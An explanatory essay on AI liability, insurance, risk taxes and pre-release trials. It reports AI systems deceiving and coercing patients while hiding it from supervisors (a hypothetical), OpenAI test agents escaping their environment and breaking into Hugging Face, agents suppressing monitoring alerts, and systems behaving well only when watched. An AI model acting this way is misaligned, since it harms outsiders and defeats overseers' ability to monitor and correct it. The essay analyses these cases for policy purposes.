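The best level of care minimizes x + h(x). The developer should then add customers until the value of serving one more, B′(q), equals that minimum. The table gives an example with three levels of care.

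| Precautions | Cost per customer | Expected harm per customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Testing | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| Testing and a long delay | $50 | $25 | $75 |

Testing without the delay is best. A strictly liable developer chooses this option because it would have to pay the total in whichever row it chose. Under a negligence rule that requires testing, the developer also tests, because testing costs $20 and skipping it would cost $100 in damages.

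The two rules differ in how many people the developer serves. Under the negligence rule, a developer that has tested owes nothing for the remaining $40 of expected harm, so it will serve someone who values the service at $30, even though this makes society $30 worse off. A strictly liable developer serves only customers who value the service at more than $60.

Weil thinks a court is unlikely to find it negligent to serve the $30 customer at all, though in principle it could. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built that kind of system.

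The choice of liability rule also affects research. Suppose an undeveloped monitoring method would cost another $10 per customer and reduce the remaining harm from $40 to $15. A strictly liable developer would save $15 per customer by using it, so it has a reason to pay for the research. A developer under the negligence rule would gain nothing, because no court yet requires the method.

In a summary of its model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, also argues for strict liability on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. But courts can sometimes infer fault without that evidence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can find fault without access to the car's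 software.

A liability rule also has to specify whether the developer or the user pays. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor, who can check an AI system's advice before acting on it. Making the doctor liable gives her more reason to check, while making the developer liable gives it more reason to make the system accurate. They find that making the user liable can be better only if it leads her to check, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough that checking is unnecessary.

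### Losses that courts do not compensate

Tort law roughly follows the distinction between transfers and real losses. In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees from as much as 40 pence a quarter to 12 pence. The court ruled against them because competing for pupils was not a legal wrong. A translator who sued an AI firm for undercutting her would lose for the same reason.

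Courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to her property. In the English case of *Spartan Steel* (1973), workmen cut a power cable and stopped a steel mill. The mill recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on other steel it could have made during the outage. If another mill filled those orders, its extra profit offset some of the loss. The legal scholar William Bishop argued in *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982) that such offsetting gains help justify the restriction.

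But if no other mill had spare capacity, the lost production was a real loss, and the rule denied compensation anyway. The same could happen when a cyberattack leaves thousands of businesses idle without damaging their property. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) proposes that courts extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This would cover hacking but not undercutting a translator, so it would not create liability for competition.

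Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, makes a similar distinction for a different reason. He would make AI companies pay for physical injuries regardless of fault, but not for market losses on investments that AI manages. He argues that companies can insure against most physical injuries because they happen separately, while a market crash hits everyone at once. By that reasoning, his scheme would not suit a catastrophe that injured millions of people together.

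Courts may also award too little for deaths. Weil says in the AXRP interview that awards tend to be lower than the values agencies place on a life, largely because they leave out what the victim's life was worth to her. If a court awards $4 million for a life worth $10 million, the developer bears only 40 per cent of the loss, even under strict liability.

### When the damage is larger than the firm

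A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such firms take too little care under strict liability. If an accident would do harm H and the firm has assets A, the firm acts as if the harm were only A.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who imagines a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage with the help of a model from Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion. Suppose a $3 billion precaution would reduce the chance of this attack from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. It would be worth buying because it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But a strictly liable firm can lose no more than its $800 billion value, so the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only $0.8 billion, and it would not buy it.

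A negligence rule can work better here, as Shavell also showed. If courts treat going without the precaution as negligent, a firm without it expects to lose 0.5 per cent of $800 billion, or $4 billion. If the firm buys the precaution for $3 billion, it owes nothing even if the attack happens, so the firm buys it. This works only if the court knows which precaution to require. Even then, the firm may serve too many customers.

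Once damages exceed a firm's assets, the firm also has no financial reason to limit further harm, as Weil observes in Noema. Bankruptcy costs the owners the same whether the damage is $5 trillion or $10 trillion. Insurance would cover little of a loss this large because, according to Weil, current policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, the equivalent of 1,000 lives valued at $10 million each.

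A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI firms jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. Five firms worth $800 billion each could together pay $4 trillion of the $5 trillion in damage. The firms would also have a reason to monitor one another, according to a longer account in Lawfare. But an AI disaster could reduce the value of all five at once, leaving much less for the victims to collect.

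### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making firms pay for the risk of a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. In a hypothetical example, an AI system recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

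The firm presumably thought the system was safe, and could not have known that it would fail in such a limited way. Suppose the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected cost of that risk was

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would charge this as punitive damages, which are damages beyond the harm a plaintiff suffered. Each patient would receive $20 million in addition to her $100,000. A firm that expected to pay $2 billion for taking the risk would have reason to spend up to that much to avoid it.

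### Whether the award must be larger

The firm faces the full $2 billion cost only if taking the risk always leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If this happens in only one of every ten equally reckless deployments, the firm expects to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. For the firm to expect to pay the full cost, the total award has to be N/r, where N is the expected uninsurable harm and r is the chance of a near miss and a successful lawsuit. With r at one in ten, the award is $20 billion, or $200 million for each patient. Weil cites the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who proposed raising punitive damages in this way when injurers often escape liability.

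Whether Weil's formula makes this adjustment depends on how courts read one term. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he sets a plaintiff's punitive award at

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A)

C_P is the harm to that plaintiff, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the firm's conduct could have been expected to cause. If the conduct had a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million of harm, C_T is $1 million and each patient receives $200 million, as required. But Weil then suggests that courts could estimate C_T from the harm the system actually caused. That would make C_T $10 million and reduce each award to $20 million, so the firm's expected payment would be a tenth of what it should be. Courts should therefore use the expected harm.

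Larger awards can bring back the judgment-proof problem, because a firm with $15 billion cannot pay a $20 billion award. A firm with assets A can pay the full charge for a disaster of size H only if near misses are at least H/A times as likely as the disaster. The method therefore works best for the richest developers. For a $1 trillion disaster, near misses must be at least 50 times as likely as the disaster if the firm has $20 billion, but only 1.25 times as likely if it has $800 billion.

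The last part of the formula gives more weight to accidents that resemble the feared disaster. E_P measures how much the risk of catastrophe falls when the firm prevents the plaintiff's kind of injury, and E_A is the average across compensable injuries. Suppose precautions that halve the harm from deception also halve the risk of catastrophe, while precautions that halve the harm from faulty dose calculations reduce that risk by a tenth. Then E_P is 1 for deception and 0.2 for dosing errors. If $10 million of harm were certain to occur, half from each cause, a victim of deception would receive $33 million in punitive damages and a victim of a dosing error $7 million. A firm that fixed its dose calculations but not the deception would still face most of the charge.

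### Whether a jury can estimate 0.2 per cent

Nobody can observe the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil proposes that expert witnesses use tests of the model to estimate how likely it was to be capable of each route to catastrophe, and how likely it was to take that route if capable. Jurors would judge the risk from what the firm knew or should have known when it released the system. They could use the accident to decide which routes to examine, but should not raise the estimate just because the accident happened. Jurors may find it hard not to do so after hearing how the patients suffered.

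In the AXRP interview, Weil says that juries need only be roughly right on average. But overestimates and underestimates by the same factor do not cancel out. If half of all juries found a risk of 0.02 per cent and half found 2 per cent, the average award would be $10.1 billion, about five times too high. Awards that high could stop a firm from releasing a system whose benefits exceeded its risks.

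Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that regulators must make their estimates earlier and with less information. That is true, but some decisions need less precise estimates than others. Suppose a $10 million precaution removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The precaution is worth requiring whenever the risk is above 0.01 per cent, so a regulator can make the right choice without knowing whether the risk is 0.02 or 2 per cent. The punitive award would differ by a factor of 100 between those two estimates.

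American law is also an obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove against AI companies. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards well above nine times compensatory damages would be constitutional. The $2 billion in Weil's example is 200 times the patients' compensation. State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they could not override the Court's reading of the Constitution.

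### The case for regulation first

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare in 2024 that tort law should mainly fill gaps until the government regulates advanced AI. As Weil summarises their case, courts cannot adequately handle very large harms, legal doctrine changes slowly, and overconfident developers may go ahead despite the threat of lawsuits. They also worry that strict liability would discourage innovation that benefits outsiders.

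Weil answers that legislatures could set the liability rules before any accident, because firms change what they do when they expect to have to pay. If the law required developers to buy insurance, overconfident ones would also have to satisfy a more cautious insurer. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so regulators can require known precautions but cannot write rules that guarantee safety. Strict liability gives firms a reason to look for better precautions.

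Strict liability can discourage innovation even when the benefits exceed the harm. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 million, provide $30 million of benefits to medical researchers who pay nothing for it, and cause $20 million of expected harm. The release would produce a net gain of $20 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million, so it would not release the model. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would release it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of such benefits to others.

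Weil would pay for the benefits directly. A $30 million grant for the medical uses would lead even a strictly liable developer to release the model. A general exemption from liability would also protect a product with the same profit and risk but no outside benefits, and releasing that product would leave society $10 million worse off. His proposal depends on governments finding and funding the right projects, which they do imperfectly.

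Benefits to paying customers don't need a subsidy because the developer can charge for them. In the translation example, the AI service cost $8 and the translator would accept no less than $40. The AI firm could therefore raise its price to cover up to $32 of liability before losing the job.

Ramakrishnan's 2026 article raises the more serious problem that fear of lawsuits gives firms a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, even though society depends on firms to find them. Under Weil's proposal, an internal test that put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent could raise the award tenfold. In theory, a firm that avoided the test would still pay for risks it should have known about, but a court may not be able to tell what the test would have found. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to check, before any accident, that developers are investigating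 and reducing their risks.

Chen and Hua (2026, *The Economic Journal*) model a firm that chooses how much autonomy to give an AI product when an extreme accident could do too much harm for full liability to be practical. Making the firm pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and improve welfare, even if the firm does less research. But when the firm can do research aimed specifically at the extreme risk, liability cannot produce a fully efficient result, and regulatory limits on that risk can work better.

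Suppose ordinary accidents cause $10 million of expected harm, and extreme ones, whose damages the firm could never pay, cause another $20 million. If courts charge three dollars for every dollar of ordinary harm, the firm's expected liability is the full $30 million. Reducing autonomy enough to halve both risks saves society $15 million and lowers the firm's liability by the same amount. But research that halves only the extreme risk saves society $10 million and the firm nothing. Under Weil's formula, that research would lower the firm's liability, because the award depends on an estimate of N, but only if jurors could tell that the risk had fallen.

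In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil says his own proposal will not work for disasters that are unlikely to have near misses. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, nobody would have a reason to sue in time. Liability also fails where the link between act and harm is too indirect, as when one developer publishes research that leads its rivals to hurry. It has little influence on governments, which often have immunity from lawsuits and respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules.

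### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to take part in the test. Cameron's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its login credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. These are real costs. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked for computing power in return. This would be a transfer from OpenAI, and its value does not measure the damage.

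Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the reported loss of data "fairly benign", since the agents took answers to a test of hacking skill. He still thinks the law should treat advanced AI as an unusually dangerous activity, because the next break-in could be much worse. Weil designed his punitive damages for this kind of accident.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also argues that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. If a million businesses each spent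 $1,000 on extra defences, they would lose $1 billion even if no agent ever attacked them, and OpenAI could probably secure its own testing environment for much less.

OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman objects that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That objection could help in a negligence case, where common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. It would not help under strict liability, and a risk to outsiders is no smaller when every developer imposes it.

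Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is not seeking damages for harm that might have happened. A court order can prevent harm, much as regulation does. Taking the profits discourages carelessness only if a lawsuit is likely. If a firm saves $50 million by testing carelessly and the state recovers it one time in ten, the firm still expects to keep $45 million.

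A jury could not work out from the 80 incidents how likely a catastrophe was. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of becoming one, there would still be about a 20 per cent chance that none did. If each had a 0.2 per cent chance, that figure would be about 85 per cent. The absence of a catastrophe makes the lower risk more plausible but does not rule out the higher one, and the two imply punitive awards that differ tenfold.

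The case also supports Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, so staying silent is legally risky too. But another developer could conclude that it is safer not to look for such problems.

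### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general rule of strict liability for AI. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that product liability is nominally strict, but influential guidance published by the American Law Institute in 1998 made claims about bad design more like negligence claims. Plaintiffs are testing several legal theories at once. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, for example, alleges negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other wrongs (PPC Land, 2026).

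A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on this law in its suit against OpenAI, which OpenAI calls "completely without merit". The law removes one defence but does not make developers strictly liable. The nonprofit still has to prove its claim under California's computer crime law, including that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access.

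Courts could go further by treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, which already carries strict liability. Weil thinks they have the power to do this but probably won't. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would have state legislatures do it for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Weil also helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island. Under it, a developer would be liable if an AI agent stole people's identities when its user had only asked it to start a business, provided that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen the theft.

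The European Union has moved closer to strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and De Chiara and colleagues note that it covers software and AI. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the producer was careless. The EU withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have presumed fault in a broader range of cases.

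The revised directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that they do not use for work. It does not cover companies' losses, so Hugging Face could not have claimed under it. A producer can also generally avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could excuse producers for some of the least understood AI failures. Because the directive covers only harm that has already happened and does not require producers to carry insurance, it leaves the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

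## Insurance, risk taxes and permission before release

A liability insurer charges a premium and promises to pay the claims that other people win against its customer. If the premium matches the claims the insurer expects to pay, it works like a tax on risk. A developer with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm would pay $100 million a year, and less if it made the accident less likely. It would pay before any accident, so it could not escape the charge by going bankrupt afterwards.

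But the premium depends on expected claims, which may be much smaller than expected harm. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) suggested that encouraging insurance could make AI companies bear the costs they impose on society. Weil and Arnold replied in an April comment that insurance cannot do this without liability. If the law does not make the developer pay for the $10 billion, no victim can win a claim, and a policy should cost almost nothing however dangerous the product is. Making insurance compulsory would not help, because every developer could buy the same nearly free policy.

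Victims can also insure themselves. A hospital insured against cyberattacks recovers some of its losses but pays the premium itself. The developer pays only if the hospital's insurer can sue it, which again requires the developer to be liable.

### What a duty to insure restores

Where liability exists, a duty to insure can deal with the judgment-proof problem. Let a firm have assets A and a policy that pays up to K, and let an accident do harm H. The firm spends x on precautions, which reduce the chance of an accident, p(x). If the insurer can see the precautions and charges a fair premium, the firm's expected cost is

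x + p(x) · K + p(x) · min(A, H − K)

The second term is the premium and the third is what the firm expects to lose from its own assets. When the policy covers all the harm (K = H), the third term disappears and the firm faces the full social cost, x + p(x) · H.

Suppose a firm has $1 billion and could do $10 billion of harm. A $20 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 1 to 0.5 per cent, preventing $50 million of expected harm. The table shows how much the firm itself saves by taking the precaution.

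| Arrangement | Firm's saving from the precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $5 million | No |
| Full cover, insurer checks precautions | $50 million | Yes |
| Cover up to $2 billion, insurer checks precautions | $15 million | No |
| Full cover, insurer cannot check | $0 | No |

With the $2 billion policy, the precaution lowers the premium by $10 million and the firm's expected loss from its own assets by $5 million, which together are less than the precaution costs. Cover of $3 billion would be just enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the firm. Even then, the firm would pay for only $4 billion of a $10 billion harm, so it might still launch products that are not worth their risk.

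The outcome in the last row is worse than having no insurance. The insurer assumes that the firm is careless and charges $100 million either way, and the firm no longer fears losing its own money. The premium still keeps the firm from launching a system that earns less than $100 million. Requiring the firm to pay the first $1 billion of any claim would restore only the $5 million incentive.

Requiring insurance adds much less to the richest developers' incentive to take precautions. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, a $3 billion precaution reduced an $800 billion firm's expected loss by only $0.8 billion. Even a $10 billion policy would raise that saving by only $10 million.

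### Why insurers struggle to price AI

Insurers have changed their customers' behaviour in other fields. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial buildings who put on new roofs to get lower premiums, and insurers that refuse cyber cover to companies with poor security. In both cases the insurer can inspect the precaution and has past claims that show how much it reduces losses.

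AI lacks some of these conditions. Tomei and colleagues list three main obstacles: outsiders cannot easily examine how a model works, courts have not settled who owes what, and many businesses depend on the same few models, so they may all fail at once.

An insurer needs more money in reserve if its customers' losses are likely to happen together. If 10,000 customers each have a separate 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 million claim, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 140, so it can manage with about $140 million. If all 10,000 use one model with a 1 per cent chance each year of failing everywhere, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion to cover the year the model fails.

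Tomei and colleagues suggest that investors could supply some of this money through catastrophe bonds. Investors lend to an insurer at a high interest rate and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The contract needs a clear trigger, such as a number of hours of service failure, but this may not match the actual losses.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Many existing business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover it by default, but insurers have started to exclude it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers that now address AI explicitly more often exclude it than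 cover it.

Carrier Management (2026) describes three ISO exclusions. One removes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's general liability policy when they arise from generative AI. Another removes coverage only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to almost any use of AI, in policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits.

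Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these clauses. The ISO forms are optional, though Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the industry relies heavily on ISO wording. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked their policies. Erin Kenneally makes a similar claim in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), but she has an interest in doing so because her company sells AI risk data to insurers.

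Excluding AI accidents from an insurance policy does not necessarily make AI less safe. A company with $100 million that loses its cover for a $10 million AI accident now bears the whole loss. If its premium did not depend on how it used AI, it now has more reason to be careful. Its victims are worse off only if it cannot pay, which is more likely when the company is small or the accident is large.

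Some insurers do sell AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a Californian start-up, has offered up to $50 million of cover for AI agents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that another start-up, Harbor, raised $10 million to monitor every agent a customer runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that can monitor and block an agent's actions is closer to the second row of the table than to the last.

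These policies suit a company whose chatbot gives a customer bad advice. Their limits are far too low for a catastrophe, and the past losses that insurers use to set prices are a poor basis for pricing one. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI hardly appear. Carrier Management cites the insurance broker Gallagher's finding that AI lawsuits rose 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, with patent and copyright claims making up about 23 per cent. Many of those claims concern who should receive the income from an invention or a book, so the amounts at stake are partly transfers. An insurer can learn almost nothing from such claims about the chance of a $10 billion accident.

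Few laws require insurance. California requires $5 million of cover from companies that test self-driving cars on its roads, but no American state requires insurance from the developers of the most advanced AI models.

### Nuclear power's capped liability

Nuclear power faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and utilities were unwilling to build reactors while the possible losses were much larger. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and at first had the government provide another $500 million of coverage. The operators later took over the government's share, and in 2024 Congress extended the law until 2065.

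Operators now have to carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large American reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the two layers cover about $16 billion. Above that, operators owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay.

The case for the law is that it compensates victims and makes the risk insurable. Victims of a serious accident do not have to prove negligence, and can claim against a fund far larger than many single operators could provide. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly paid living expenses to families who had left their homes. Operators also have a reason to watch one another, because they share the cost of one another's accidents. That year they founded an institute to inspect their plants.

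Some evidence suggests that fear of open-ended liability can discourage useful work. In a paper on the speed of AI adoption, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent when courts seemed likely to extend product liability.

The case against this system is that the public bears the worst risks. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost well over $100 billion. If an American accident did $100 billion of harm, an operator with one reactor would be responsible for less than 1 per cent of it, about $666 million, counting its insurance and its share of the second layer. The industry as a whole would pay $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $84 billion.

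Removing the cap would not produce the missing money. Japanese law set no limit on what Fukushima's owner, Tepco, had to pay, but Tepco could not pay it all, and the government rescued the company. The cap changes little for an operator that could not pay much more than its share under the Act, but the duty to insure helps. A cap would matter a lot for a large AI developer, and a duty to insure would help little. If Congress capped AI liability at $16 billion, a firm worth $800 billion would lose 98 per cent of its financial reason to prevent a $5 trillion attack.

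Nuclear safety does not depend on liability alone. Reactor operators also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects plants and can shut them down. A law that capped AI developers' liability without requiring a licence would weaken one safeguard without adding another.

### A tax set in advance

A government could instead tax the risk. If an AI system has a chance p of doing harm H to outsiders, the right tax is p · H, which the developer pays at release. The developer could not avoid the tax by going bankrupt later, and no court would have to trace the harm to its source.

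Weil and Arnold call such a tax impractical because nobody can measure AI risk in advance. They contrast it with a carbon tax, which works because a tonne of coal releases a known amount of carbon dioxide wherever someone burns it. Suppose two AI models need the same amount of computing, but one has expected harm of $1 million and the other $100 million. A tax on computing would charge both the same amount, say $50 million. It would stop the safer model if it earned $20 million, and would allow the dangerous one if it earned $60 million. It would also give neither developer a reason to make its model safer, because the tax would not fall when the risk did.

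Faivre and Cen point out that a tax can still help by raising money, for example for public safety work, even if it does not make firms bear the cost of the harm they do. That is a reasonable use of a tax on AI, but the rate then has to be based on what the government needs to spend, not on the damage done.

Economists have long debated whether to put a price on harm or limit its quantity. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the answer depends on how quickly costs and benefits change. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) adds a reason to prefer limits. A tax leads the firms that can cut harm cheaply to cut it most, but if the harm that is cheap to cut also matters least, the cuts happen in the wrong places. A regulator that does not know how the cost of cutting a harm relates to how much that harm matters, and wants to guard against the worst case, does better with a limit on quantity.

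### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes can also fail because a regulator and a developer may honestly disagree about how dangerous a system is, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes.

Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited group. A test may reveal how much harm the system does to people who are not using it. If μ people take part, the chance of finding out is

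π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α

where κ is the number needed to be certain and α is less than 1, so the first testers add the most information. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

Suppose a million people would each pay $50 a period for the system. The regulator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is harmless, and otherwise expects it to do $125 of harm to outsiders for every user. Expected harm is then $100 per user, which exceeds the $50 benefit, so each person in a test costs society a net $50. A successful test is worth $10 million, because there is a one-in-five chance that a million people can safely have something worth $50 to each of them. If κ is 500,000 and α is one half, the best test has 20,000 people.

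The developer is more optimistic and puts the chance that the system is harmless at two in five. If the government taxes the harm that actually occurs, the developer expects to pay only $75 per tester. It also expects the test to be worth $20 million, because it thinks good news is twice as likely. It therefore tests 320,000 people. A developer that was 70 per cent sure the system was harmless would expect a tax of $37.50 per user, which is less than the price, and would release it to everyone at once.

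The government could instead charge $100 per tester in advance, based on its own estimate. This corrects the developer's view of the cost but not its view of the test's value, so the test is still four times too large. The table shows the results over both periods, using the regulator's estimates.

| Policy | People in test | Chance of learning | Net cost of test | Expected later gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
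| Limit on test, then approval or withdrawal | 20,000 | 20% | $1 million | $2 million | +$1 million |
| Tax on expected harm | 80,000 | 40% | $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Tax on actual harm | 320,000 | 80% | $16 million | $8 million | −$8 million |

A tax of $150 per tester would reduce this developer's test to 20,000 people, but the right tax for a developer that shares the regulator's view is $100. If the regulator asks developers for their views, every developer has a reason to claim that it shares the regulator's. The best single rate is therefore a compromise that is right for few developers.

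The regulator can avoid the problem by limiting the size of the test. It allows a test on up to 20,000 people, then approves the system if the evidence is good enough and orders its withdrawal if not. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator would like a larger test, so all of them test exactly the number allowed, and the regulator does not need to know what they believe.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the limit also works when a developer cannot pay more than it earns. A tax on actual harm then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk, because the developer ignores any damage it could not pay for. They think compulsory insurance and taxes set in advance can come closer to the best outcome in this case. As evidence that developers sometimes choose to run limited trials, they note that Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.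 Developers in their model also choose to run trials, but include too many people.

The best outcome in this result is defined by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer in the example is right, the test of 20,000 people produces an expected gain of $3.5 million, while the test of 320,000 would have produced $8 million. The paper therefore shows how to carry out a regulator's judgement, but does not show that the judgement is sound. It also assumes that the regulator knows how much a trial of a given size will reveal. A trial with 20,000 users may reveal common problems but miss a disaster that happens once in a billion uses, or a system that behaves well only while people are watching it closely.

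The comparison also depends on the kind of tax. Guerreiro and colleagues consider taxes that charge the same amount for each user. They acknowledge that a tax would work as well as the limit if it took all the developer's revenue whenever the developer exceeded the approved number of users, but such a tax would effectively ban exceeding that number.

### A common estimate of the risk

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to taxes. In his model, scientists choose between two technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. If the government can tax each technology according to its expected harm, the tax leads to the best use of both and, under certain assumptions about research, the best division of scientists between them.

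He also argues that a ban can prevent research that would make a technology worth using. Suppose a technology is worth $1 billion today and would be worth $2 billion after more research, and that it does $1.5 billion of harm in either case. It should stay off the market today. A $1.5 billion tax would keep it off but leave developers a reason to do the research. A ban on use would remove that reason. A ban on research would be even worse, because people could keep using the harmful version.

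Gans then considers a government that can tax only harm it has already proved. Liability does at least as well as this tax, because it makes developers also take account of harm they suspect but nobody has proved. The tax does at least as well as a ban on use. The ranking changes if the harm is very large. If the technology in the example did $3 billion of harm, no foreseeable improvement would make it worth using, and the case for a ban would be stronger.

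The two papers differ mainly in what they assume about beliefs. In Gans's model, everyone has the same estimate of the risk, so the government knows how developers will respond to a tax. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that taxes work in that case. If the developer in their example shared the regulator's estimate of one in five, a tax on actual harm would lead it to test exactly 20,000 people. Taxes fail in their model because developers are more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator cannot observe by how much.

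The choice therefore depends partly on how much developers and regulators disagree about a risk. They probably disagree little about how often a chatbot invents a legal citation, because anyone can count the errors. They disagree widely about catastrophic risks, and so do leading AI researchers. This favours taxes or liability for frequent, measurable harms, and trials and approval before release for rare, disputed ones.

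### Waiting when harm cannot be undone

A trial is useful only if the regulator can act on what it learns. If nobody can reverse a release, Guerreiro and colleagues would allow it only when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. In the example above, they would forbid even the small test. Letting anyone download a model is close to this case, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

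Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology when some uses may be impossible to reverse. Their technology raises growth but may have a hidden danger, which would appear as a disaster at an unknown time. If it does, some industries will be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes the danger less likely. If μ is the chance that the danger exists and λ is how often it would show itself, then

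dμ/dt = −λ · μ · (1 − μ)

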